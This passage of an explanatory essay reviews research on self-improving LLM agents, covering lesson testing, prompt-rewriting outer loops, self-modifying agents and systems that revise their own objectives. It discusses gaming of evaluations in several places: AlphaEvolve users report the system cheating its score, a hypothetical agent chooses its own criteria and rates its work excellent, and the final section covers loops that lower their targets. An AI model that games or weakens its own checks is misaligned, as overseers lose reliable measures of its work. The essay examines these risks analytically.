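One agent had learned to edit an existing calendar event instead of creating a new one whenever a request contained the word "reschedule". The lesson raised scores by 10.4 points on the tasks it was meant to help with, but it failed 3 of the 16 misfire tests because some of those requests were about adding a second event or changing a reminder. The program narrowed the condition to cases where exactly one event matched and the user clearly wanted to change its time. The gain fell to 7.6 points, but the lesson passed every misfire test, so the harness stored it. "Always go back" is also too broad, and a test task that required the agent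 to open a product would have exposed the problem.

In one run, the method stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Another 101 helped enough on the tasks they were meant for but failed at least one other test. A harness that checked only for a gain would have stored these 101 too.

Tang and colleagues report higher scores than many other methods, but several of those methods used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the testing. They learned more by changing one part of their method at a time. AppWorld, the benchmark in the table, has agents complete tasks in simulated apps such as a calendar.

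| Version | AppWorld score | Stored lessons that proved harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| No tests on tasks the agent can already do | 76.9% | 8.1% |
| No misfire tests | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| A model's opinion in place of automatic checks | 74.1% | 9.4% |
| Free-form lessons without stated conditions | 72.9% | 11.3% |

The misfire tests therefore prevented many bad lessons, and asking a model for its opinion worked poorly compared with checking results. Making the model state when a lesson applies mattered most.

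The method takes many runs, since testing one lesson can require 40 tasks, each done with and without it. It also needs tasks that a program can score and the agent can safely repeat. A simulated calendar app can provide such tasks, but a web shop can't have the same customer check out twice to see whether a lesson helped.

### Training a model to use its memory

These remedies change what an agent stores, not the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) instead trained four small open models on easier kinds of task and tested them on harder kinds left out of training. During use, the weights were frozen and the agent could retrieve two full trajectories, mostly from a scripted expert. For the harder tasks, the memory contained expert attempts at the same kinds of task.

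On the harder ALFWorld tasks, Ministral 3-8B succeeded 47.5% of the time with retrieval and no extra training. Ordinary training on successful trajectories raised this to 67.2%. Adding retrieved trajectories to the training prompts, to train the model to use them, raised it to 88.5%. Both trained versions learned from the same easier tasks and used the same memory in the test, so the 21.3-point difference between them comes from training with retrieved trajectories. In ScienceWorld, the same method raised success on harder tasks from 28.1% to 42.2%, but the smallest model, Gemma 3-4B, gained nothing on those tasks.

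Some of the useless lessons in Zhao and colleagues' experiment may therefore have contained information that the models couldn't use. Special training may not be the only solution, since some frontier models with frozen weights now improve at games from their own experience. But most of Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues' agents were learning from an expert's work, not from their own failures.

They also tested whether the trained agent could learn from itself. Ministral attempted 61 of the harder ALFWorld tasks without retrieval and failed them all. With only these failed attempts in memory, it did substantially better on a second try at the same tasks. This was another repair, since the agent didn't have to apply what it had learned to anything new. In ScienceWorld, giving the agent its own first attempts made its second ones worse.

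## Fixed prompts and loops that rewrite them

Stored lessons add text to an agent's prompt, but the instructions around them usually stay as a programmer wrote them. BabyAGI sends the same three templates in every cycle, and a Ralph loop sends the same prompt file on every pass. A fixed prompt is one whose instructions don't change in response to results. The agent's findings can't correct a fault in those instructions, so the fault recurs in every run until a person or an outer loop edits the text.

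### What a fixed prompt prevents

An agent with a fixed prompt can still react to new information. If a test fails, the error message enters the context, and the model may try something else. But the agent keeps the same rules for choosing tasks, ordering them and deciding when to stop.

Suppose an agent runs a web shop and has to increase sales. Its task list always has plenty of blog posts to write and plenty of product pages to repair because they lack a size or a delivery time. Each post adds 1 sale a week, and each repaired page adds 6. The prioritisation prompt, like BabyAGI's, contains the objective and the names of waiting tasks but no results. The model puts blog posts first because attracting new customers sounds closest to the objective. In ten cycles, the agent writes eight posts and repairs two pages, which adds 8 × 1 + 2 × 6 = 20 weekly sales. Writing two posts and repairing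 eight pages would have added 2 × 1 + 8 × 6 = 50.

The shop's database holds the sales figures, and the model may receive them while it carries out a task. The step that orders the list never does, so the second run has the same result as the first. At 20 each, ten runs add 200 weekly sales. If someone corrected the prompt after the first run, the other nine would add 50 each, for a total of 20 + 9 × 50 = 470.

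At least two edits would work. One is a rule that page repairs come before blog posts, which helps until every page is complete. The other is a new blank in the template, which the script fills with the average result for each kind of task. The second edit is better because the order of tasks can then change with the results, without anyone editing the prompt again. So an agent with a fixed prompt can still learn. Huntley's Ralph prompt, for instance, had the agent record build commands for later sessions. What an agent can learn depends on what information its prompt lets it record or receive, and the web-shop agent's prompt had no place for sales results.

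### The case for leaving the prompt alone

A stable prompt preserves the objective because every session starts from the owner's own words. If a model rewrote the whole prompt after each run, "increase sales without offering discounts" might become "increase sales" after a few rewrites. A stable prompt also makes runs comparable. If the instructions and the tasks both change between runs, a better result could come from either.

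An outer loop can keep most of these advantages. The owner can put the objective in a part of the prompt that the program isn't allowed to edit. The program can also keep the other instructions fixed during each run and label the results with the version number. Runs under version 4 are then comparable with each other, and with runs under version 3 on the same tasks.

A better reason for caution is that harmless-looking edits can do great damage. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (*GEPA*, 2025) used a program to search for sentences that, when added to a prompt, would make a model do worse without contradicting the task. Adding the trivia it found, about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. Few people would have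 predicted this from reading the prompt, so an outer loop has to test its edits.

### An outer loop for instructions

The systems that rewrite instructions differ in their details, but a careful one goes through these steps:

1. Run the agent with the current version of its instructions on a set of tasks.
2. Save the trajectories, also called traces, with the scores and the version number.
3. Have a model read the traces, look for a failure that recurs, and work out which instruction caused it or failed to prevent it.
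4. Have the model propose an edit to that instruction.
5. Run the old and new versions on the same tasks, under the same conditions.
6. Release the new version if it does well enough, or reject it and record why.
7. Keep the old version, watch the next runs, and restore it if results get worse.

Autoresearch applies a similar rule to a training script, but a good edit to the instructions can improve the agent itself.

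Step 5 tests both versions on the same tasks because tasks vary in difficulty. As in Tang and colleagues' tests of lessons, the comparison uses the difference between the two scores on each task. Suppose the old version scores 20 on a hard task and 80 on an easy one, and the new version scores 25 and 84. The differences of 5 and 4 suggest a small, steady gain. If each version had attempted a different task, the 60-point gap between the tasks would have hidden that gain.

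### GEPA: rewriting prompts from traces

A score alone gives a model little information to use in step 3. If the web-shop agent learns only that its last run scored 20, it can't tell whether the blog posts or the repairs caused the low score. Agrawal and colleagues' method, GEPA, therefore uses the text that a run produces, including the model's reasoning, tool results and any error messages from the evaluator.

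GEPA changes only prompts. In each round it picks an existing version of the system and runs it on a small batch of training tasks. A model then reads the current prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback, and writes a new prompt for one part of the system. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on a larger validation set.

Results depend heavily on which version of a prompt the loop edits next. GEPA finds the top-scoring version for each validation task, drops any that another version beats on every task, and picks at random from the rest, favoring versions that lead on more tasks. If version A leads on six tasks and version B on four, GEPA edits A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, even if B's average is much lower. It still edits B because B may contain a good instruction that A lacks. On four sets of tasks, this rule raised the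 average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 12.4 points. Always editing the version with the best average raised it by 6.1 points, because the search kept reworking one idea.

One system that Agrawal and colleagues improved is designed to answer questions that need two searches. Its original prompt for the second search listed only the fields the model would receive and those it should produce. The new prompt adds that the second search should look for what the first one missed, with the example of a question about a whole region when the first search found only the population of one parish. With the system's new prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini's score on these questions rose from 38% to 69%.

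Across six sets of tasks, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2% to 54.9%. Reinforcement learning, which changed the model's weights, raised it to 48.9% and used 24,000 attempts per set, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. Reinforcement learning did better on one set, the competition mathematics problems. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, so their benefit wasn't limited to Qwen3-8B.

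### Instructions that shrink when a model rewrites them

A model that rewrites a long document may leave most of it out. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AppWorld, the simulated apps that Tang and colleagues also used. An existing method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had the model rewrite all its accumulated advice after each task. After 60 steps, the advice was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the advice to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no advice.

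Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. Their method, ACE, prevents it by never letting a model rewrite the whole text. ACE stores the instructions as a list of separate items, such as a strategy or a common mistake. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful. One model call attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the trace, and a third turns them into a few new or corrected items. An ordinary program then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates. A bad edit can damage one item but leaves the rest unchanged.

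On AppWorld's test tasks, ACE raised the average score of an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA raised it to 46.4%. A simpler version of ACE, with no separate call to draw lessons and only one pass through the training tasks, reached 55.1%. ACE did almost as well (57.2%) when it learned without the correct answers, because the agent can tell from failed commands in AppWorld that something went wrong.

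Feedback mattered more in financial analysis, where a wrong label produces no error message. When ACE learned during the test without correct answers, accuracy on one labelling task fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Storing advice as separate items protects good advice from a careless rewrite, but it doesn't prevent bad advice from being added.

Agrawal and colleagues count short prompts as an advantage of GEPA, while Zhang and colleagues argue that models do better with long, detailed ones. The disagreement partly reflects differences between tasks. A prompt for an agent that uses dozens of apps has to explain how each one behaves, but Zhang and colleagues accept that a few general instructions may work better for tasks like the two-search questions above.

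### Asclepius: a manual revised between shifts

GEPA and ACE mostly learn from tasks that take minutes. *Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises the instructions of an agent that runs a simulated emergency department for a six-hour shift. The department has four beds for twelve patients, who arrive at different times, and some get worse if they are treated too late. A model grades the agent from 1 to 5 on its diagnoses, whether it took the critical actions, its speed, and where it sent each patient.

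The agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, started with a manual written by hand. It usually made the right diagnosis but often failed to order the full treatment. After each round of shifts, a second agent, the proposer, read the earlier manuals, their scores and the records of individual patients. It then edited the best manual so far under three rules:

- Each edit must address a failure seen in at least three patients, from more than one shift.
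- The manual must not contain answers for particular patients.
- Each edit must change what the agent does, not just the wording.

The proposer went through ten rounds on the same six groups of patients, and Yuan and colleagues chose the seventh manual, which had the best overall score. It added a routine for going through seven categories of treatment before sending a patient on, and guidance on 13 more kinds of case. It also corrected some existing advice, such as a dose of blood thinner meant to prevent clots and too low to treat them.

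The full system has two other parts: a library of treatment guidance, and subagents that separately handle the order of patients, diagnosis and treatment. Yuan and colleagues tested the parts on the six groups used for the search and on four that the proposer never saw. These are the overall scores:

| Version | Groups used in the search | Held-out groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original manual | 3.81 | 3.78 |
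| Revised manual | 4.08 | 3.82 |
| Original manual with library | 3.93 | 3.91 |
| Original manual with subagents | 3.76 | 3.97 |
| Revised manual with library and subagents | 4.17 | 3.97 |

On the held-out groups, the full system's score for critical actions rose from 2.90 to 3.54, a statistically significant gain. But little of that improvement seems to come from the manual. The manual alone added 0.27 points on the groups used in the search and only 0.04 on the held-out groups. When Yuan and colleagues kept the library and subagents and changed only the manual, the revised version added 0.02 points on the held-out groups, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.88).

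The three-patient rule was sensible but evidently not enough. Guidance on 13 kinds of case helps only if those kinds appear again, and a new group of twelve patients may include few of them. Each version also ran only once on each group, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Another part of the problem was that the agent followed its manual less as the run went on. The original manual required the agent to treat patients before sending them on. The agent sent on 16% of patients with at most one treatment order in the first two hours and 57% in the last two. With the revised manual, the share still rose from 7% to 39%. In the last two hours, it was 29% with subagents working from the original instructions and 12% with the full system. A better-worded rule is of limited use if the model stops following it after four hours, and splitting the work into shorter contexts may help more.

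### OpenLoopEvolve: testing before release

The proposer in Asclepius worked between experiments, so a bad manual could harm only its own test. An agent that revises its instructions during real work needs more protection. *OpenLoopEvolve* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from the management of statistical models, in which a new version, the challenger, must beat the current version, the champion, before replacing it.

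OpenLoopEvolve revises a file that its developers call a loop policy, which contains rules for eight parts of the agent's work: observing, planning, using memory, acting, checking results, recovering from failures, stopping and spending its budget. These include the rules for choosing and stopping, which a fixed prompt leaves unchanged. Each version has a number and a record of its parent version and the evidence for the change.

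A model uses recent traces to propose a new policy, the challenger, and the program runs it against the current policy, the champion, on the same tasks. The program releases the challenger only if it has a higher average score and valid evidence behind it, avoids serious losses in its worst runs, and stays within the resource limits. The agent finishes its current task under the old policy and switches at the start of the next, so every result comes from a single version. If results later get worse, the program restores the parent version and keeps traces from the bad period out of that round of learning.

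Wang and colleagues tested two modes on YC-Bench, where an agent runs a simulated business for a year. The online mode revised the policy during the year and tried 12 alternative policies in all. The offline mode searched for a better policy beforehand and then kept it fixed. All agents used the same DeepSeek model, and each result is an average of three simulated years.

| Agent | Final funds | Tasks completed successfully | Businesses that survived the year |
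|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own agent | $518,158 | 77.2% | 1 of 3 |
| With the starting policy, never revised | $365,976 | 73.9% | 1 of 3 |
| With online revision | $878,602 | 87.9% | 2 of 3 |
| With a policy revised beforehand | $974,628 | 91.8% | 3 of 3 |

The starting policy made the agent worse, so some of the later gain came from repairing a poor set of rules. Both modes also beat the benchmark's own agent, which is a fairer comparison, by 70% and 88%. The agent with the best result used a prompt that an outer loop had improved beforehand and that stayed fixed throughout the year.

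Three simulated years are a small sample for a business that can go bankrupt through bad luck. Wang and colleagues didn't run a version that released every challenger without a test, so we can't tell from the results how much the protection contributed. They also don't specify whether the offline search learned from different simulated years than those in the test.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

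A manual or a policy can only change how the agent uses the tools it has. If the agent's editing tool can replace only whole files, an instruction to make small changes won't help much. An agent that can edit its own program can build a better tool.

The idea is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 was a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code once it had proved that the change would help (recounted in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). Practical agents cannot produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from ACE's) replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks.

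The system starts with one simple coding agent, with tools for running commands and editing whole files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the modified agent and puts it in the archive if it can still edit code. The language model's weights stay frozen, so only the harness changes.

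After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in its sample of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20%. It had learned to view and replace parts of files. It also made several attempts at each task and had a model choose the best, so some of the gain came from repetition inside the agent. But the agent also did better than the original on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages that this search had not used, scoring 28.9% compared with 14.2%.

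Two comparisons help explain the gains. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the later agents were better at editing agents. When the program kept only the latest version instead of an archive, a bad edit made later progress harder. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents, and a strict keep-or-undo rule would have discarded both.

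The system could not change the rules for choosing agents from the archive or the steps for proposing a feature. *Hyperagents* (2026) goes further by combining the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the edits into one program that can rewrite all of itself. Other successors change different parts. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to develop by a measure based on all of its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools while working on a task.

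### FreeEvolve: learning how to search

An outer loop usually follows a fixed procedure too. A programmer decides in advance how many tasks to test, how often to repeat each test and when to stop. If the procedure keeps every edit that wins one noisy comparison, it will repeat that mistake in every search, much as the web-shop agent kept choosing blog posts.

*FREEEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent make these decisions. The agent, Claude Code, receives a goal, another agent to improve (the worker), an evaluator, some tasks and a time limit. Its only guide to running the search is a short instruction file. It can change the worker's prompt and code, but not the model, the tasks or the evaluator. In one search it undid three edits that had lowered the score but kept a useful library from them. It also traced the worker's cut-off answers to the worker's own prompt by testing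 just 2% of the tasks.

With the original instruction file, this freedom improved the workers by only 0.6 points on average. Kong and colleagues then applied the same method to the instruction file itself. A second agent revised the file, ran complete searches with each revision, and judged each revision by the workers it produced. The revised files contained more specific advice, such as starting with tests that use few resources and repeating a test when two versions are close.

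To check that the files themselves had improved, Kong and colleagues gave each one to a new agent with a fresh worker and tested the result on held-out tasks. "Rewritten without results" means a model improved the instruction file without seeing any searches.

| Held-out tasks | Unimproved worker | Original file | Rewritten without results | Learned file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench (bank customer service) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.9% | 47.1% |
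| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 55.4% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 59.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 61.0% | 61.7% | 64.5% | 70.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.9% | 81.4% | 78.7% | 83.1% |

The gains over the unimproved worker range from 2.2 to 13.8 points. The smallest gain is well within the variation between repeated tests, but the learned file did best on all four. It also beat the file that a model had simply rewritten, so the experience of running searches must have helped.

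The learned procedure didn't always suit other work. A file learned on customer service raised the ARC-AGI-2 score to 64.3%, higher than the score with the file learned on those puzzles, but lowered the Terminal-Bench score to 76.5%. A file learned on customer service and command-line tasks together did better than the original on all four benchmarks.

Kong and colleagues also compared the best workers from FreeEvolve's full two-level search with those from GEPA and Hyperagents. FreeEvolve's workers scored clearly higher on three of the four benchmarks. On τ³-bench, for example, they scored 51.7%, compared with 35.6% and 36.8% for the other two. GEPA led on Terminal-Bench, with 84.7% to FreeEvolve's 82.5%. The searches had unequal resources, since the other methods stopped after five rounds without improvement, while FreeEvolve had 24 hours and could run five searches at once.

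### Edits that fit only the test cases

The manual in Asclepius is one case of a wider problem. An outer loop that reuses the same tasks can improve the score by writing instructions that suit those tasks and few others. Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions on those tasks also makes that version look better than it is.

In FreeEvolve, Kong and colleagues repeated the τ³-bench search with different models running it, but kept the worker's model the same.

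| Model running the search | Score on search tasks | Score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.4% | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.5% | 51.7% |

Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 reached nearly the same score on the search tasks, but Haiku's was slightly higher, so choosing by that score alone would have selected the worker from Haiku's search. On new tasks, that worker was no better than the original, while the one from Opus's search gained 18 points.

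Smaller losses are common. In a separate search on Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks it used for testing, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Agrawal and colleagues found a worse case with a version of their search that always edited the leading prompt. Its final prompt scored 30.4% on one set of new tasks, while the original scored 36.9%. The search returns the candidate with the best validation score, and the candidates include the original, so the new prompt must have scored at least as well as the original on validation.

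Rules about how to write edits, such as the three-patient rule, can remove the most obvious cases of memorised answers, but they can't replace testing on tasks that the proposer never sees. An edit to the web-shop agent's prompt that names one product is easy to catch. A rule that all product pages need a size chart looks general, but it may have done well in its test only because the test pages were all for shoes.

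### What a revision costs

Most model calls go to testing edits, since writing one takes only a few. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA spends most of its attempts scoring prompt versions on the validation set. It needed only 79 to 737 attempts on training tasks to reach its best results. ACE skips this validation for each edit, which helps explain why it adapted to AppWorld in 2.6 hours and 357 attempts, compared with 15 hours and 1,434 attempts for GEPA. However, a harmful item can enter ACE's list because the new version doesn't have to outperform the previous one.

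Long tasks make testing much slower. Asclepius needed 60 simulated shifts to run ten rounds on six groups of patients. At 78 minutes each, the shifts would take 78 hours if run one after another. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. It saved some time by testing each new agent on ten tasks first and moving on to larger sets only if the agent passed. In FreeEvolve, one search on τ³-bench with a learned instruction file used 1.19 billion tokens, not counting those used to learn the file.

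Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the agent will use the new instructions. OpenLoopEvolve's offline search used at least 24 million tokens to test policies, about as many as the agent then needed to run its business for two simulated years. Over twenty years of similar work, the search would add about 10% to the agent's token use. If an agent will do a job only once, those tokens would be better used on the job itself.

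## Revising the objective between runs

An outer loop such as GEPA can rewrite an agent's prompt many times, but it evaluates every version with the same metric. This works as long as a higher score means better work. If the metric measures the wrong thing, better prompts only help the agent raise its score without improving its work. Some outer loops therefore revise the metric between runs, which can correct a bad objective but can also replace a good one.

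### Tasks, proxies and purposes

Suppose the owner of the web shop wants lasting profit, but a program scores the agent's work by counting weekly orders. The order count is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants.

The agent may decide to repair the shoe pages next, choosing a new subtask as BabyAGI did in every cycle. The program still counts orders to find out whether the repair helped.

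An outer loop may detect that customers return a third of what they order, and start subtracting returns from the order count. This changes the proxy, but the owner's purpose is still lasting profit.

The agent may also spend so long writing blog posts to attract visitors that it starts to pursue visitors for their own sake and fills the blog with celebrity gossip. This changes the blog's purpose without the owner's agreement.

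A new proxy can be hard to tell from a new purpose by the wording alone. A program might switch from counting orders to counting visitors because visitors predict later sales, or because visitors are easier to get. To find out which, someone has to compare the new count with the owner's purpose, or with a close measure of it, such as the shop's profit over several months.

### The two-level problem

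Let x be a candidate, such as one version of a product page, and let c be the criteria in force. The inner loop looks for the candidate with the highest score f under those criteria:

x*(c) = the x that maximises f(x, c)

The outer loop tries different criteria and applies a further judgement, g, to what each of them produces:

c* = the c that maximises g(x*(c))

Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes autonomous scientific discovery as what mathematicians call a bilevel problem, in which the outer decision is how to design the objective and the inner decision is how to design a candidate.

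In the web shop, if the inner loop scores pages by orders, it might choose a page with a countdown clock that rushes customers. That page brings 60 orders a week, but customers return 20 of them within days. If the inner loop subtracts returns from orders, it might choose a page with an accurate size guide, which brings 50 orders a week and 4 returns. If g is profit over the next three months, and the size guide earns more, the outer loop keeps the second set of criteria. The inner loop couldn't score pages by three-month profit, because each test would take three months.

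Now suppose g is only the agent's opinion. The agent could make the number of rewritten pages its new criterion, rewrite 200 pages and judge the result excellent. This would satisfy both formulas, although nothing in them depended on a customer. In Park and Choi's signup experiment, the agent couldn't alter the count that exposed its mistakes. An agent that chooses its own criteria can build a mistake into the score, and it will then work towards that mistake in every later run.

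### Reward design before SAGA

Researchers automated this kind of revision for robots before they applied it to scientific discovery. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. People usually write the formula for the reward by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were not the best possible.

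In Eureka, GPT-4 writes and revises the reward formula. It reads the code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, then writes 16 formulas. A separate program trains a robot controller with each one and measures how well the controller does the task. GPT-4 then receives the best formula, its result, and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 more. Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 formulas per task.

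The final measure of success, F, stays fixed throughout and serves as g. On 20 of the 29 tasks, F records only success or failure. A robot that has just started learning nearly always fails, so F alone would give it little to learn from. A good reward also gives credit for partial progress, such as moving a hand closer to an object.

Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. To check whether the gain came from trying more formulas, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 at once, as many as in two rounds. The results were worse than after two rounds of revision. Without the record of how each part of the reward had changed, the average score on the nine tasks from one of the two test sets fell by 28.6%.

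F itself may miss something people care about. When Ma and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run, they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments. The resulting humanoid was a little slower but more stable than the one trained with the best automatic reward, and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it. Eureka could not have made that correction alone, because it does not revise F.

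### How SAGA works

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (a different team from the one that tested context length), extend the idea to problems where no program can calculate F. Their system, SAGA, searches for new molecules, materials and industrial processes. A scientist describes the goal in ordinary language and can supply some starting objectives. SAGA then works in rounds:

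1. The planner, a language model, reads the goal and the last round's analysis. It proposes objectives, each with a description, a direction (higher or lower) and sometimes a weight.
2. The implementer turns each objective into a program that calculates a score. It reuses an existing program if one fits. Otherwise it searches the web for a method, writes the code and tests it. If it can't find a reliable method, the planner has to propose something else.
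3. The optimiser searches for candidates that score well. This is the inner loop. By default, a language model proposes variations on the best candidates so far, and a program keeps the highest-scoring ones.
4. The analyser studies the scores and runs its own calculations on the candidates. It writes a report with suggestions for the planner and decides whether to stop.

After the last round, another agent can compare the candidates from all rounds with the original goal and choose the best ones, because the last set of objectives may not have been the best.

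SAGA has three modes, which differ in how much scientists take part. In co-pilot mode, they can change both the planner's objectives and the analyser's report. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the report, and the planner decides how to respond. In autopilot mode, SAGA runs without them.

### The antibiotic run

Du and colleagues used SAGA to look for new antibiotics. The starting objectives were high predicted activity against bacteria, low predicted toxicity, novelty, the absence of structures found in known antibiotics, and similarity to compounds that suppliers sell.

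When the optimiser ran alone with these objectives fixed, it over-optimised predicted activity. The molecules it found scored high on activity but were much less drug-like according to QED, a standard score that combines properties such as size and solubility. A molecule can kill bacteria in a dish and still make a poor medicine, for example because the body breaks it down too quickly.

At first, the autopilot run followed the same pattern. In the first round, average predicted activity rose from 0.0008 to 0.1051, while drug-likeness fell by 0.054 and safety by 0.071. The analyser found that more active molecules tended to be less drug-like (correlation −0.37). It also reported that 80% of the highly active molecules contained primary amines and 40% contained morpholine rings, chemical groups that the body tends to break down.

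The planner responded with a new objective, metabolic stability:

stability = 1 − 0.15a − 0.12m − 0.18p − 0.10k

Here a is the number of primary amines in the molecule, m the number of morpholine rings, p the number of unprotected phenols, and k the number of aldehydes and ketones. The score can't go below zero. A molecule with two primary amines and one morpholine ring scores 1 − 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.58. SAGA multiplies its scores together, so this molecule would need 72% more predicted activity to match an otherwise equal molecule with none of these groups.

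SAGA also added a stricter version of QED with penalties for large, flexible molecules. With both additions, the search moved towards molecules that were active and drug-like, and more of them passed the final checks. Experts later confirmed that the program for metabolic stability was correct.

No laboratory result entered the loop between rounds, so in autopilot mode g was the analyser's assessment of the candidates. That is better than an agent's opinion of its own work, because the analyser counted chemical groups and calculated correlations. But decisions about whether those groups mattered, and whether the penalty for an amine should be 0.15 or 0.05, depended on what the models had already learned about chemistry.

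### What the comparison isolates

SAGA reruns the optimiser in every round, so it may do better than the optimiser alone simply because it searches for longer. That probably doesn't explain the difference in drug-likeness, because a longer search on the original objectives would give the optimiser more time to over-optimise activity. SAGA's chemical process designs are some further evidence against this explanation, because the optimiser starts training from scratch in every round and so doesn't benefit from earlier training, though Du and colleagues do pick the best designs from all rounds.

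The choice of evaluation metrics is a bigger problem. Du and colleagues judged the antibiotics on 11 metrics, including QED, and say that SAGA had no access to them during the search. But the goal they gave SAGA included drug-like properties, which are usually measured with QED, and all three modes proposed a QED score in the first round. The optimiser alone used only its starting scores, which didn't include QED, so it wasn't optimising for that metric.

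A fairer test would give the optimiser a full list of objectives at the start, written by a chemist or by a model that had read the same goal but seen no results. If SAGA still did better, the difference would be due to the revisions between rounds. Du and colleagues' analysis suggests that these revisions may have helped little in the antibiotic task. Objectives added after the first round didn't clearly raise the share of molecules that passed, and the three modes did about equally well. Metabolic stability is the best example of SAGA learning from its results, but it isn't among the 11 metrics.

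One experiment does test the objectives separately from the rest of SAGA. Du and colleagues ran REINVENT4, an existing program for designing molecules, first with the starting objectives and then with those from the end of the autopilot run. It did better with the later objectives, so they were useful to a different search program too, although the final checks still favoured any method that optimised drug-likeness.

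### From predictions to the laboratory

Laboratory tests avoid the problem of choosing metrics because they directly measure whether a compound stops bacteria. Du and colleagues had 28 compounds made and tested them on *E. coli*. Four stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to penetrate. Only one of the four, compound 8, did little harm to two kinds of human cell at the dose needed to stop the bacteria. It is unlike known antibiotics, but Du and colleagues say it needs to be more potent and better at entering bacteria.

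According to the paper's supplement, the researchers looked for close relatives of SAGA's molecules that suppliers could provide, scored those again, and had an expert make the final selection. The supplement also says the search targeted another bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. The tests show that SAGA with expert help can find a promising starting point, but not whether revising the objectives helped, because no compounds from the optimiser alone went to the laboratory.

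The second laboratory test involved nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, designed to bind PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system. Of 24 designs, three bound to it, with dissociation constants between 300 and 400 nanomolar (lower means tighter binding). None of the usual computer scores showed a statistically significant difference between these three and the other designs. SAGA's combined score did (p = 0.03), but with only three binders and many scores to compare, one such result could easily be luck.

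SAGA needed 12,000 protein structure predictions to design its nanobodies, while two leading design programs, Germinal and BoltzGen, needed 21,120 and 60,000. These figures exclude the language model calls in SAGA's outer loop. The three systems also search in different ways, so SAGA's lower count may have little to do with revising objectives.

### Why let a program choose the score

Automatic revision can help because people often can't specify the right proxy in advance. In the nanobody results, for example, no standard score identified the binders on its own. A fixed proxy also becomes riskier as the search improves, because a stronger optimiser is better at finding candidates that score well for the wrong reasons.

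People already revise objectives by hand. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes users of AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite programs to raise a score. Before a search, a separately prompted model looked for common ways to cheat the score, but new ones still appeared. One user said often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The users typically ran a trial search, watched what it did and restarted with a modified objective. An outer loop that could reliably revise the objective would save them many restarts.

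Revision can also make a target harder. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a loop that flags criteria which nearly every run meets, since these can't separate good runs from bad ones. A model then proposes stricter criteria based on behaviour that is common in successful runs and rare in failures. For example, it might replace "The agent adapts its strategy when previous actions fail" with a rule about what the agent must do after the same action fails twice.

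### How a target gets easier

The argument against letting a loop revise its own objective is that it can raise its score by lowering the target. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because an outer loop that selects criteria under which more runs succeed will tend to end up with lenient ones.

A lenient revision can look reasonable. In SAGA's autopilot run on nanobodies, the main measure of predicted binding averaged 0.405 in the first round, well below the 0.7 that the analyser treated as high confidence. It didn't improve in the second round, and the planner then cut its weight from 3 to 2 to make room for other features of the binding surface. This may have been sensible, since those features also affect binding. But a loop that was abandoning the hardest part of the task would make the same change, and its total score could then rise without any improvement in predicted binding.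 In semi-pilot mode, where a scientist commented on each report, the planner raised the same measure's weight in response to a small fall.

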